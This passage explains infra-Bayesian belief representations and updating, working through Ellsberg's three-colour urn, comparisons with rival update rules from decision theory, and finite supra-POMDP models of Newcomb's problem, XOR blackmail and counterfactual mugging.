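In the last row, a pair with any nonzero weight fails the test. If it puts weight w on outcome 0, a large enough payoff on that outcome with the opposite sign to w will outweigh the offset. So (2δ₀, 0) is no longer redundant in this row, because at a payoff of −1 it is worth −2, while (δ₀, 0) is worth −1.

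The payoff range has to be fixed before upper completion, because the completed set works only for payoffs in that range. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the completion of (δ₀, 0) contains (δ₀, 0) + c(−δ₀, 1) for every c ≥ 0. At f(0) = 2 this pair is worth 2 − c, which falls without bound as c grows. The signed pairs therefore encode the payoff range in the belief set, and the original duality theorem gives h the value −∞ at any payoff function that takes values outside 0 to 1.

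### The change of definition

A reader asked why the theory uses sa-measures if all the minimal points must be a-measures. Appel answered that adding an sa-measure to an a-measure can give another a-measure that is better at every payoff and that adding a-measures alone would never produce. The step from (δ₀, 0) to (0, 1) is an example, except that the two pairs tie when f(0) = 1. Without sa-measures, there would be no simple way to state that the belief set already contains everything one could add.

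Appel considered two ways of avoiding signed measures. One is to complete the set with sa-measures and then discard every member with a negative part, as Appel and Kosoy did when they applied the theory to policies. The resulting set is well defined, but it no longer corresponds neatly to a concave function. The other is to add only a-measures, which amounts to allowing any payoff from 0 upwards. Appel objected that if payoffs have no maximum, there is no clear reason to normalise by requiring that a constant payoff of 1 be worth 1 rather than that a constant payoff of 10 be worth 10. Appel recalled that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which completion to use.

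The definition changed later in 2020 to the version used for the four classes in the previous section (the last row of the table). Under this version, upper completion adds only pairs (0, b) with b ≥ 0, so a belief set contains only a-measures, and lowering the offset is enough to find a minimal point.

The change made minimal points easier to work with, but a bigger reason for it was that several constructions worked better with unrestricted payoffs. Appel had spent a month trying to make these constructions behave well for payoffs between 0 and 1. They included the intersection of two belief sets, measures of distance between beliefs, and a joint belief that fixes what the agent thinks about each of two quantities but leaves open how they depend on each other.

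The revised definition also has drawbacks. Appel's worry about normalisation still applies, because 0 and 1 are no longer the worst and best payoffs, so requiring h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 is partly a convention. The revised definition also distinguishes between beliefs that are equivalent for some agents. The values f(0) and min(f(0), 1) belong to one belief under the original definition but to two under the revised one, where the first is crisp and the second is cohomogeneous. An agent whose utility always lies between 0 and 1 would make the same choices with either belief.

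### What a finite model loses without them

Aryal and colleagues, whose program stores only extreme minimal points, describe their setting as finite and "non-signed". Leaving out the signed pairs does not change such a model's lower expectations, since each signed pair lies above an a-measure that also belongs to the belief. However, the stored points no longer form the upper-complete set that the original duality theorem recovers from h, and a list of a-measures can contain redundant entries. For payoffs between 0 and 1, for example, a list containing only (δ₀, 0) represents the same belief as a list containing both (δ₀, 0) and (0, 1), but comparing the lists entry by entry would not reveal this.

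Signed measures therefore remain useful for deciding which entries to drop, even if the program never stores a signed measure. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the pair (m, b) is redundant beside (m′, b′) if b − b′ is at least the total amount by which the weights in m′ exceed those in m. For (0, 1) beside (δ₀, 0), the difference and the total excess are both 1, so the program can drop (0, 1). To compare an entry with mixtures of the others, as the betting example requires, the program can use linear programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. If it skips these tests, it uses more memory than necessary but still computes the right values.

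Dropping an entry, however, makes the list reliable only for the payoff range in use at the time. If the program removes (0, 1) when payoffs are at most 1 and then evaluates a payoff of 2 on outcome 0, it returns 2, whereas the original pair of a-measures gives 1. Using a wider range later requires starting again from the full list or rescaling the new payoffs to fit between 0 and 1. When masses and offsets vary, rescaling can change which option the agent prefers, as the stakes in the betting example showed.

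## Updating on an observation, worked on a three-colour urn

Daniel Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a standard example in decision theory since 1961, is small enough to work through in full. It shows how an agent that starts with an ordinary credal set needs masses and offsets after a single observation.

### Two plans and one observation

A third of the balls in the urn are red. The rest are black or yellow, in proportions the agent does not know. If the chance of black is q, the chance of yellow is 2/3 − q, and q can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The credal set contains one distribution for each q. The worst q gives the whole two-thirds to whichever of black and yellow pays less, so

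h(f) = ⅓ f(red) + ⅔ min{ f(black), f(yellow) }.

Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent receives a payoff fixed in advance. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1. Suppose the agent plans its bet before the draw. If yellow pays 0, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. If yellow pays 1, red is still worth 1/3, but black is worth 2/3 because the agent knows that two-thirds of the balls are black or yellow, so it plans to bet on black. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes this pair of preferences as typical of people who face Ellsberg's problem.

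Dynamic consistency requires that the plan chosen before an observation is still preferred after it. Elementwise conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the credal set, fails this test. Given that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is

⅓ / (⅓ + q),

which runs from 1/3 when q = 2/3 up to 1 when q = 0. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. The agent bets on red whatever yellow would have paid, so it abandons its plan in the case where yellow pays 1.

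The problem extends beyond Bayes' rule. As Hanany and Klibanoff point out, the choices that remain after "not yellow" are the same in both problems. Any rule that depends only on those choices must select the same one both times, so the agent departs from one of its two plans. An agent that foresees this would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow. When yellow pays 1, committing to black in advance is worth 2/3, whereas learning this and switching to red is worth 1/3, so the agent would pay up to 1/3 to avoid the information.

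Elementwise conditioning goes wrong because it lets the worst case change after the observation. Once yellow is ruled out, the worst urn for a bet on black is the one with no black balls. Before the draw, though, the agent had a two-thirds chance of drawing yellow from that urn and receiving 1, which made up for the bet having no chance of winning otherwise. Bayes' rule discards those possible winnings, so an a-measure records them in its offset.

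### The update step by step

Let L be the observed event, and let g be the off-event payoff, which measures how well things go where L did not occur. The infra-Bayesian update of Kosoy and Appel applies four steps to every pair (m, b) in the belief set.

1. Cut the measure m down to L, discarding its weight elsewhere.
2. Add to b the value that m gave to g outside L.
3. Subtract the same number from every offset, namely the value that the original belief gives to a payoff of 0 on L and g off L.
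4. Divide all the weights and offsets by whatever number makes a constant payoff of 1 worth 1 again.

Upper completion then restores any redundant pairs that the definition requires. The functional form does the same thing in one line. If h′ is the updated lower expectation,

h′(f) = [h(f on L, g off L) − h(0 on L, g off L)] / [h(1 on L, g off L) − h(0 on L, g off L)].

N is the denominator in step 4. Kosoy and Appel call it the probability of L relative to g, but add that when g is not 0, it is better understood as how much is at stake inside L. For a credal set, N is the lowest probability of L in the set when g = 0 and the highest when g = 1.

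Rearranging the formula gives the result that they state as Proposition 14:

h(f on L, g off L) = h(0 on L, g off L) + N · h′(f).

If two options yield the same g outside L, updating changes their values only by a common shift and a common positive factor. The agent therefore keeps its whole ranking of such options, including ties. The update fails if N is 0, which happens when nothing the agent could receive inside L affects its worst case. This corresponds to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

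With a single distribution μ, the off-event payoff makes no difference. The expected value splits into a part from L and a part from outside it, so the formula becomes

[μ(f on L) + μ(g off L) − μ(g off L)] / μ(L) = μ(f on L) / μ(L),

which is Bayes' rule. If the agent knew that q = 1/3, for instance, yellow would contribute g/3 to every option, and subtracting g/3 would leave even chances of red and black for any g. A minimum over several distributions does not split in this way, because the distribution that is worst for the whole option need not be worst for either part.

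### Three payoffs on yellow

In the urn, step 1 leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and q on black, and step 2 produces an offset of (2/3 − q)g. Step 3 has nothing to subtract, since the urn may contain no yellow balls, in which case a payoff of 0 on red and black is worth 0 overall. The divisor is

N = ⅓ + ⅔g.

The table gives the results for payoffs between 0 and 1, with elementwise conditioning for comparison.

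| Payoff on yellow | N | Updated value of f | Bet on red | Bet on black | Constant payoff of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | f(red) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | ½ f(red) + min{½, f(black)} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | ⅓ f(red) + ⅔ f(black) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Any (elementwise) | – | min{f(red), ⅓ f(red) + ⅔ f(black)} | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each bet's updated value by N recovers its value before the draw, as Proposition 14 requires when the shift is 0. For g = 0, the products are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red. For g = 1, they are 1/3 and 2/3, so it bets on black. Both choices match its plan before the draw. When yellow pays 1/2, both bets are worth 1/3 before the draw and remain tied after it.

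For g = 0 and g = 1, the answer reduces to a single distribution, which lies at one end of the range produced by elementwise conditioning. When yellow pays nothing (g = 0), the worst urn contains no black balls, so an agent who hears "not yellow" can be sure the ball is red. When yellow pays 1 (g = 1), the worst urn contains no yellow balls, so the agent learns nothing from the observation, and the chances stay at 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black.

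The middle row needs masses and offsets. Two pairs determine it:

- Mass 1/2 and offset 1/2, with all of the weight on red. This comes from the urn without black balls.
- Mass 3/2 and offset 0, with a weight of 1/2 on red and 1 on black. This comes from the urn without yellow balls.

No credal set could value a constant payoff of 1/2 at 3/4, but the value of the original plan explains the figure. With a payoff of 1/2 on yellow, raising the payoff on red and black from 0 to 1/2 raises the value of the whole plan from 0 to 1/2. Raising it again from 1/2 to 1 adds only 1/6, because the worst urn is now the one with no black balls, where the payoff on black has no effect. The first increase therefore accounts for 3/4 of the total gain of 2/3.

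The observation does not have to be certain. Suppose a witness says "not yellow" whenever the ball is red or black, but also half the time when it is yellow. Kosoy and Appel let L be a function that gives each outcome the probability of the report, and they evaluate L·f + (1 − L)·g in place of the payoff pieced together from f and g. With g = 0, the updated value is

½ f(red) + min{ f(black), ½ f(yellow) }.

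Yellow stays in the outcome space at half its former weight, and the belief again has two masses, 1 and 3/2. The agent can update on either kind of observation without restriction when the outcome space is finite, but on infinite histories sharp events must satisfy a continuity condition.

### Unequal masses from two known urns

A belief can need unequal masses even when the off-event payoff is 0 and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a ball comes from one of two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 40 black and 50 yellow balls, and urn 2 holds 20 red and 80 yellow. The agent has no idea which urn was used, so its credal set contains the two distributions and all their mixtures. Yellow pays 0, and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

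Cutting leaves urn 1 with weights of 0.1 on red and 0.4 on black, and urn 2 with 0.2 on red. A constant payoff of 1 is worth 0.5 under the first and 0.2 under the second, so the divisor is 0.2 and

h′(f) = min{ 0.5 f(red) + 2 f(black), f(red) }.

The masses are 2.5 and 1 because "not yellow" was 2.5 times as probable in urn 1 as in urn 2. Elementwise conditioning resets both masses to 1 and loses this information, which can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent can bet on red or take a certain 0.3, but only if the ball is not yellow. Before the draw, the bet is worth 0.1 and the certain payment is worth 0.06. After the infra-Bayesian update, they are worth 0.5 and 0.3, so the bet is still better. Under elementwise conditioning, red has a chance of only 0.2 in urn 1, so the bet is worth 0.2 and the agent takes the 0.3.

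If yellow pays 1 instead, step 3 has work to do. The offsets after step 2 are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.8 for urn 2, so the agent subtracts 0.5 from both and then divides by 0.5. The result is

h′(f) = min{ 0.2 f(red) + 0.8 f(black), 0.4 f(red) + 0.6 }.

The certain 0.3 is now better than the bet, which is worth 0.2. This agrees with the plan, since with a payoff of 1 on yellow, the certain option was worth 0.65 beforehand and the bet was worth 0.6.

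The two results illustrate which of the four classes an update preserves. With g = 0, the update adds nothing to the offsets, so a homogeneous belief stays homogeneous. With g = 1, the update moves any mass a measure has outside L into its offset. In a cohomogeneous belief, mass and offset therefore still add up to 1 after steps 1 and 2, and the shift and rescaling preserve that total. The pairs above, for example, have masses of 1 and 0.4 and offsets of 0 and 0.6. A credal set belongs to both classes, so it always becomes homogeneous when g = 0 and cohomogeneous when g = 1.

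Neither update necessarily preserves C-additivity, because measures that assigned L different probabilities lose different amounts of mass. With any other off-event payoff, updating a credal set can produce a set outside all four classes, as with the urn at g = 1/2, where the two pairs have different masses, offsets and totals.

### Further observations and priors over beliefs

An agent that updates twice with the same off-event payoff reaches the same belief as if it had updated once on both observations together, so the order doesn't matter. Kosoy and Appel showed that when the two payoffs differ, a single update still gives the same result if its off-event payoff combines the two. For an update on L and then L′, the combined payoff equals the first payoff g outside L, and the second payoff g′ on the part of L that the second observation rules out.

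Suppose that yellow pays 1/2, and that after hearing "not yellow" the agent hears "not red". Only black is left. Let red pay g′. The first update gave ½ f(red) + min{½, f(black)}, so the second gives

[½g′ + min{½, f(black)} − ½g′] / ½ = min{ 2 f(black), 1 }.

The payoff on red cancels because the chance of red is known. This leaves min(2t, 1), the single-outcome belief used earlier. A single update on black, with 1/2 on yellow and g′ on red, gives the same answer. If yellow had paid 0 instead, the second update would have failed, because the worst case would have been an urn with no black balls, and the payoff on black would not have affected the value of the plan.

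An agent can also hold an ordinary prior over several infradistributions, and Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 6 gives the update rule. The agent updates each infradistribution separately, multiplies its prior weight by its own N, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem with N in place of the likelihood.

For example, let the agent give probability 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to a second urn with equal numbers of all three colours. For the second urn, N is 2/3 whatever yellow pays. For Ellsberg's it is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on g. After "not yellow", the weight on Ellsberg's urn is therefore

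- 1/3 if yellow pays 0,
- 1/2 if yellow pays 1/2,
- 3/5 if yellow pays 1.

With g = 1, mixing the two updated beliefs in the proportions 3/5 and 2/5 gives 0.4 f(red) + 0.6 f(black). Updating the average of the two original lower expectations gives the same result. The average is ⅓ f(red) + ½ f(black) + 1/6, and subtracting 1/6 and dividing by 5/6 gives 0.4 f(red) + 0.6 f(black).

A hypothesis under which nothing inside L matters, for instance because the agent is doomed whatever it does, has N = 0 and drops out. Weights can also shift towards hypotheses under which more is at stake, as they do in the example when yellow pays 1, so they should not be taken as the probability that the ball came from Ellsberg's urn.

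### The rule in decision theory

Kosoy credits the equivalent rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published it in a 1993 paper on updating ambiguous beliefs. They fixed one option as the background for comparing all others. After an event, one option is better than another if it would have been better beforehand with both options given the background option's payoffs wherever the event doesn't occur.

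The same 1993 paper discusses a maximum likelihood rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the event its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In Ellsberg's urn it keeps q = 2/3 and agrees with the infra-Bayesian update for g = 1. With the two known urns, maximum likelihood keeps only urn 1 and values a bet on black at 0.8, whereas the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 also uses urn 2 and values the bet at 0.6.

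Hanany and Klibanoff proved that if the updated belief must itself be a credal set over the observed event, no update rule can always preserve the ranking of options that pay the same outside that event. Their counterexample uses a narrower version of the urn, with q between 1/4 and 5/12. They make black the known colour, so the colours here are swapped. Every option pays 1 on yellow, and the other payoffs may exceed 1. With payoffs listed in the order red, black, yellow, one of the best available options is (5, 3, 1), and two of its rivals are (17/4, 4, 1) and (23/4, 2, 1).

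All three pay more on red than on black, so for any credal set over red and black, their worst-case expected payoffs occur at the lowest probability of red, β. If β is below 4/7, the agent comes to prefer the first rival to (5, 3, 1), and if β is above 4/7, it comes to prefer the second. To avoid both new preferences, β must be 4/7. But at that value (27/4, 0, 1) is worth 27/7 and (4, 3, 1) only 25/7, although they were equally good before the draw.

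When yellow pays 1, the indifference curves of the original preferences bend where the payoff on black passes 1, because the worst-case proportion of yellow balls changes there. A credal set over red and black can produce a bend only where red and black pay the same amount, so it cannot reproduce this one. Masses and offsets allow a bend elsewhere, such as the one at f(black) = 1/2 in the table.

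Hanany and Klibanoff responded by requiring only that the option the agent chose stay optimal among the available options that pay the same outside the event. An agent with a credal set can meet this condition by applying Bayes' rule to some of its distributions and discarding the rest. In the narrower urn, elementwise conditioning puts the chance of red between 4/9 and 4/7. The rule of theirs that discards the fewest distributions keeps the range from 1/2 to 4/7 when yellow pays 0, and from 4/9 to 1/2 when yellow pays 1.

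The value 1/2 lies in both ranges, so it works in both problems. Hanany and Klibanoff then add a hedge that pays 19/36 on both red and black. For the agent to keep to its plan, the chance of red must now be at least 19/36 when yellow pays 0 and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1, so no single value works in both. They also proved that a rule that turns credal sets into credal sets must depend on the menu of available options, as well as on the observation and the chosen option. The infra-Bayesian update depends on the off-event payoff but not on the menu, because its result need not be a credal set.

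### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

An obvious complaint about the update is that it mixes up belief and desire. Suppose two agents start with the same credal set and learn that the ball is not yellow. Because they would have received different amounts for a yellow ball, one becomes certain that the ball is red and the other gives black a probability of 2/3.

The complaint is fair if h′ is supposed to report the evidence. Given that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, which is the answer elementwise conditioning gives. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* provides decision-theoretic axioms for updating all the distributions in this way. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, deny that any single operation deserves to be called the update of an imprecise probability model. The infra-Bayesian rule is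 instead meant for ranking the remaining options so that they fit the plan, and the payoff on yellow is relevant to that ranking.

Decision theorists call a rule consequentialist if it ignores whatever the observation has ruled out. Hanany and Klibanoff review results showing that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together force an agent to maximise expected utility under a single distribution, provided the agent cares only about which payoff it receives in which state. Any other rule must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism, as does Hanany and Klibanoff's own approach. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, keep it. Under their rule, a conditional value depends only on payoffs within the observed event, and the agent works backwards from the last stage. As a result,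 the agent may care when uncertainty is resolved, even if the final payoffs stay the same.

### Whether the update is only bookkeeping

Proposition 14 makes the updated ranking agree with the original one by construction, so one could argue that the agent might as well have kept its plan and skipped the update. This is partly right, because the agent needs g to compute the new offsets. In the urn, g is the payoff on yellow. If the agent also had a decision to make after a yellow ball, g would depend on what it would have done there, so part of the plan has to exist before the update can start. An agent that used g = 0 when yellow paid 1 would bet on red and break its plan, just as it would under elementwise conditioning.

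The same objection applies to Bayes' rule, which also reproduces the choices of an agent that planned everything in advance. Both rules are useful because an agent facing a long series of observations doesn't have to keep track of the payoffs in every branch it has ruled out. After an infra-Bayesian update, one number per measure stands in for everything that might have happened outside L, and the result is another infradistribution, which the agent can update on the next observation.

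A deeper worry is whether the earlier plan deserves any authority. A reader pressed this with a variation on one of Appel's examples. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has two hypotheses about its payoff and no probabilities for them:

- Under the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- Under the second, it earns 1/2 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.1.

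Always saying "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.75 under the second. Naming the side that came up has expected payoffs of 1 and 0.3, so the first policy has the better worst case. Suppose the coin comes up heads. Under elementwise conditioning, "heads" earns at least 0.1 while "tails" might earn nothing, so the agent should say "heads". The infra-Bayesian agent also adds each hypothesis's expected payoff from the case where the coin lands tails, 0.5 and 0.25, and still says "tails". The reader could not see why the agent's preference before the flip should override its preference after seeing the result.

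Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing obviously binds an agent to its old ones. In her view, the update describes what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions. It also suits learning algorithms, because learning guarantees are stated relative to the prior. She allowed an exception for agents that reason better later than they did earlier, for example because they have since run a computation.

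In the coin example, an agent that will say "heads" on seeing heads can guarantee itself only 0.3 in advance, while the consistent agent can guarantee itself 0.5. This is a strong reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian update for a system whose designer picks its rule beforehand, or that meets the same problem many times. The reason is weaker for someone who faces the choice once and cares only about their current situation.

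### Credal sets that stay consistent

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) identifies the credal sets that avoid this problem for agents that apply the worst-case rule at every stage and ignore what the observations have ruled out. Such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it conditions each distribution in its credal set and the set is rectangular.

For an observation that says only whether L occurred, rectangularity means that one can take the probability of L from one distribution in the set, the conditional chances inside L from another and those outside L from a third, and the combination is still in the set. The worst case inside L then no longer constrains the worst case elsewhere. Let a be the lower expectation of f after elementwise conditioning on L, and c the lower expectation of g after conditioning on its complement. The value before the observation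 is

min over s of [s·a + (1 − s)·c],

where s runs over the possible probabilities of L. If those are all above 0, this rises whenever a does. So for a rectangular set, the infra-Bayesian update ranks the remaining options exactly as elementwise conditioning does, although it may attach different numbers to them.

Ellsberg's credal set is not rectangular for the news "yellow or not". The distribution with q = 2/3 makes "not yellow" certain, and the one with q = 0 makes red certain given "not yellow". Combining these two probabilities gives an urn with only red balls, which the agent knows to be false. Epstein and Schneider considered repairing the set by adding the distributions needed to make it rectangular. With the full range of q, the chance of red then runs from 1/9 to 1, even though exactly a third of the balls are red. If yellow also pays 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 before the draw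 and a bet on black is worth 0. The agent is now consistent, but only because it no longer prefers the bet on black before the draw. Epstein and Schneider found the same reversal in a version of the urn with q between 1/6 and 1/2, and concluded that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

They argue that such settings are the exception in economics and finance, where a modeller usually describes uncertainty one step at a time. One of their examples is a random walk that moves up or down by one unit, with the chance of moving up known only to lie in an interval around 1/2. If any value in the interval is possible at each step, regardless of earlier moves, the resulting credal set is rectangular. The agent can then condition each distribution in the set separately without abandoning its earlier plans.

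Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent is going to learn. Suppose the news from Ellsberg's urn is whether the ball is red. The chance of red is 1/3 throughout the credal set, so there is only one value to combine with the conditional chances of black and yellow, and the original set is already rectangular. After hearing "not red", the infra-Bayesian update gives

[⅓g + ⅔ min{ f(black), f(yellow) } − ⅓g] / ⅔ = min{ f(black), f(yellow) },

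whatever red would have paid. This is the credal set of all distributions over black and yellow, and elementwise conditioning produces exactly the same set.

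## Missing probability in finite models of Newcomb's problem and its relatives

After a credal set is updated with an off-event payoff of 1, each pair's mass and offset still add up to 1, so the offset doesn't have to be listed separately. If the weights in a measure add up to 0.7, the offset must be 0.3. Infra-Bayesian theorists use this shorthand to model agents whose choices someone else has predicted. With it, the best-known puzzles about prediction take only a few lines of arithmetic in a finite model.

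### Probability that adds up to less than 1

A contribution on a finite outcome space X is a function θ that gives each outcome a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The theory of contributions uses losses instead of payoffs. A loss function L gives each outcome a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and its expected value under θ, written θ(L), is the sum of θ(x)L(x) over all outcomes x.

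A supracontribution Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution and is downward closed. This last condition means that if Θ contains θ, it also contains every contribution whose weights are nowhere larger than those of θ. The worst case is now a maximum:

E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of θ(L).

Reducing a weight never increases the loss, so the smaller contributions don't affect the maximum. They are redundant in the same way as the pairs that upper completion adds. *infra bayesian logic* uses the older name "ultracontributions" and extends the definition from finite sets to compact Polish spaces, which are spaces whose topology comes from a compact metric.

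To get back to payoffs, let L = 1 − f and write θ as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution. Then

1 − θ(L) = 1 − λ(1 − μ(f)) = λμ(f) + (1 − λ).

A contribution of mass λ is an a-measure with offset 1 − λ. The largest expected loss corresponds to the smallest value. If at least one contribution in Θ has mass 1, the resulting belief is normalised and belongs to the cohomogeneous class.

In the belief built from A and B, for example, A as a contribution has weight 1/4 on red and 3/4 on black, and B has weight 1/2 on red and 0 on black. A bet on black has a loss of 1 if the ball is red, so its expected loss is 1/4 under A and 1/2 under B. The larger loss is 1/2, which gives the bet the same value as before, 1/2.

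One can also put the missing probability on an extra outcome that always pays 1. A then gives red, black and the extra outcome probabilities of 1/4, 3/4 and 0, while B gives them 1/2, 0 and 1/2. A credal set on three outcomes therefore reproduces a belief that no credal set on two outcomes can. Halving the stake on black doesn't halve the value, because the extra outcome still pays 1.

Contributions also make precise Kosoy's idea that a distribution can belong to a belief to a degree. The degree of μ in Θ is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which pμ is in Θ. In the example, A's own distribution has degree 1, even chances of red and black have degree 3/4, and certainty of red has degree 1/2. If the true distribution has degree p above 0, the expected loss under it is at most E_Θ[L]/p. For the bet on black, this limit is 2/3 under even chances, and the true expected loss is 1/2. If red is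 certain, the agent loses the bet and the limit is 1, the full loss, so the belief guarantees nothing.

A contribution cannot have a mass above 1, since the extra outcome would then need a negative probability. This excludes the betting belief generated by 3δ₀ and δ₁, and the belief with masses 2.5 and 1 from the two known urns. Pairs whose mass and offset add up to more than 1, such as mass 1 with offset 1/2, don't fit either.

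Adding a second extra outcome, which always pays 0, lets the model represent these beliefs up to a scale factor. For the betting belief, dividing both masses by 3 gives one distribution that puts probability 1 on δ₀, and another that puts 1/3 on δ₁ and 2/3 on the outcome that pays 0. Under the resulting credal set, every payoff function has a third of its original value, so the ranking of options stays the same. But the agent has to remember the factor of 3, because it matters when the agent averages this belief with others under a prior.

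### Storing the prediction in the state

Reinforcement learning often models the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state that the agent may not see, each action leads to a new state with known probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. A fuzzy supra-POMDP replaces these probabilities with supracontributions. One supracontribution describes the initial state, and each combination of state and action has its own supracontribution describing the next state. The worst case is over every way of picking one contribution from the relevant supracontribution at each step.

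To model a problem with a predictor, let the state record the policy that the predictor expects and the observations so far. At the start of each round, or episode, the supracontribution leaves the predicted policy completely open. After that:

- If the agent's action matches the predicted policy, the problem's own probabilities determine the next observation.
- If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the only contribution available is zero, and that branch ends.
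- At the end of the episode, the predicted policy is completely open again.

A branch that ends in a contradiction adds no loss, just as if it had led to the best possible result. A wrong prediction can therefore hurt the agent only on branches where the agent never contradicts it.

### Newcomb's problem, blackmail and a coin flip

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A perfect predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by their effects, and it recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because the choice is evidence about the contents.

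Suppose that $1 million has a loss of 0 and $1,000 has a loss of 1. If the agent one-boxes, a correct prediction leads to the million and a wrong one leads to a contradiction, so its worst-case loss is 0. If it two-boxes, a wrong prediction leads to a contradiction, but a correct one leaves it with $1,000 and a loss of 1. The agent therefore one-boxes, as Aryal and colleagues' simulated agent does.

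Without the rule about contradictions, a one-boxer whom the predictor expected to two-box would get nothing, while a two-boxer would get at least $1,000. A maximin agent would then take both boxes.

XOR blackmail shows what happens when only some of the probability disappears. The agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 exactly when one of these statements is true:

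- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

An agent that pays gets the letter when there are no termites, so it loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1 million with probability 0.01. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when there are termites. It loses nothing with probability 0.99 and $1 million with probability 0.01. If $1 million is a loss of 1 and $1,000 a loss of 0.001, the expected losses are

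paying: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

refusing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The supra-POMDP must also allow for wrong predictions. Suppose the state records a prediction that the agent will refuse, but the agent pays. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 there are termites and a letter arrives. The agent pays, contradicting the prediction, and this 0.01 of probability vanishes. The remaining contribution has mass 0.99 and an expected loss of 0, so the worst case for paying is still 0.01099. If the prediction is that the agent will pay but it refuses, the 0.99 branch on which the letter arrives vanishes. The other branch has termites and no letter, which gives a loss of 0.01, the same as under a correct prediction.

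Refusing is therefore better. Causal decision theory also recommends refusing, but evidential decision theory recommends paying, because for someone who has received the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites.

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because once the agent sees heads, paying can only cost it money. On a scale where winning $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1, ending with nothing is a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.99. Paying has an expected loss of 0.5 and refusing about 0.99.

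Here a wrong prediction is nearly as bad for the agent as a correct one. If the agent pays but the state encodes a prediction that it will refuse, the heads branch vanishes and the agent gets nothing on tails, so its expected loss is about 0.495. A correct prediction gives an expected loss of 0.5, so that remains the worst case for paying.

The table gives the expected loss for each policy, with the mass that survives a wrong prediction in brackets.

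| Problem | Agent's policy | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | 0 | 0 (mass 0) | 0 |
| | Two-box | 1 | 0 (mass 0) | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 (mass 0.99) | 0.01099 |
| | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 (mass 0.01) | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 (mass 0.5) | 0.5 |
| | Refuse | 0.99 | 0 (mass 0.5) | 0.99 |

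### Why the prediction has to stay open

Treating contradictions as the best possible result could tempt an agent to act against its own expectations. Appel examined this with the cosmic ray problem, an objection to evidential decision theory. Going left yields 0.4 and going right yields 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's choice and corrupt its later decisions, which makes the payoff 0. The agent is 99.9% sure it will go left, and believes it would go right only because of a ray. An evidential agent therefore avoids going right, which keeps the belief true.

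Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent holds this belief as a single distribution. To evaluate an action, it keeps the part of the distribution in which it takes that action and counts the missing probability as a payoff of 1. Left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999. The agent goes right only because it was almost sure it would go left. Right happens to be the better path, but by the same reasoning the agent would choose a disastrous action that it had been sure it would never take.

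Appel's remedy is to place Knightian uncertainty on the agent's own choice, with at least one distribution for each intended action. If a ray flips either choice with probability 0.001, the distribution for intending to go right gives 0.999 to going right safely and 0.001 to a ray that sends the agent left. Left is still worth 0.4006, but right is now worth 0.5005, because its worst case comes from this distribution, in which the agent probably does go right. If going right actually triggers the ray, the same distribution gives the ray probability 1, so right is worth 0 and the agent goes left. In the supra-POMDP, leaving the predicted policy open has the same effect.

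### When the model's best policy is the right one

In the three problems in the table, the worst case always equals the loss under a correct prediction. More generally, the worst case can't be lower than that loss, because a correct prediction is always among the possibilities. The worst case can be higher if a wrong prediction harms the agent without giving it a chance to contradict the prediction.

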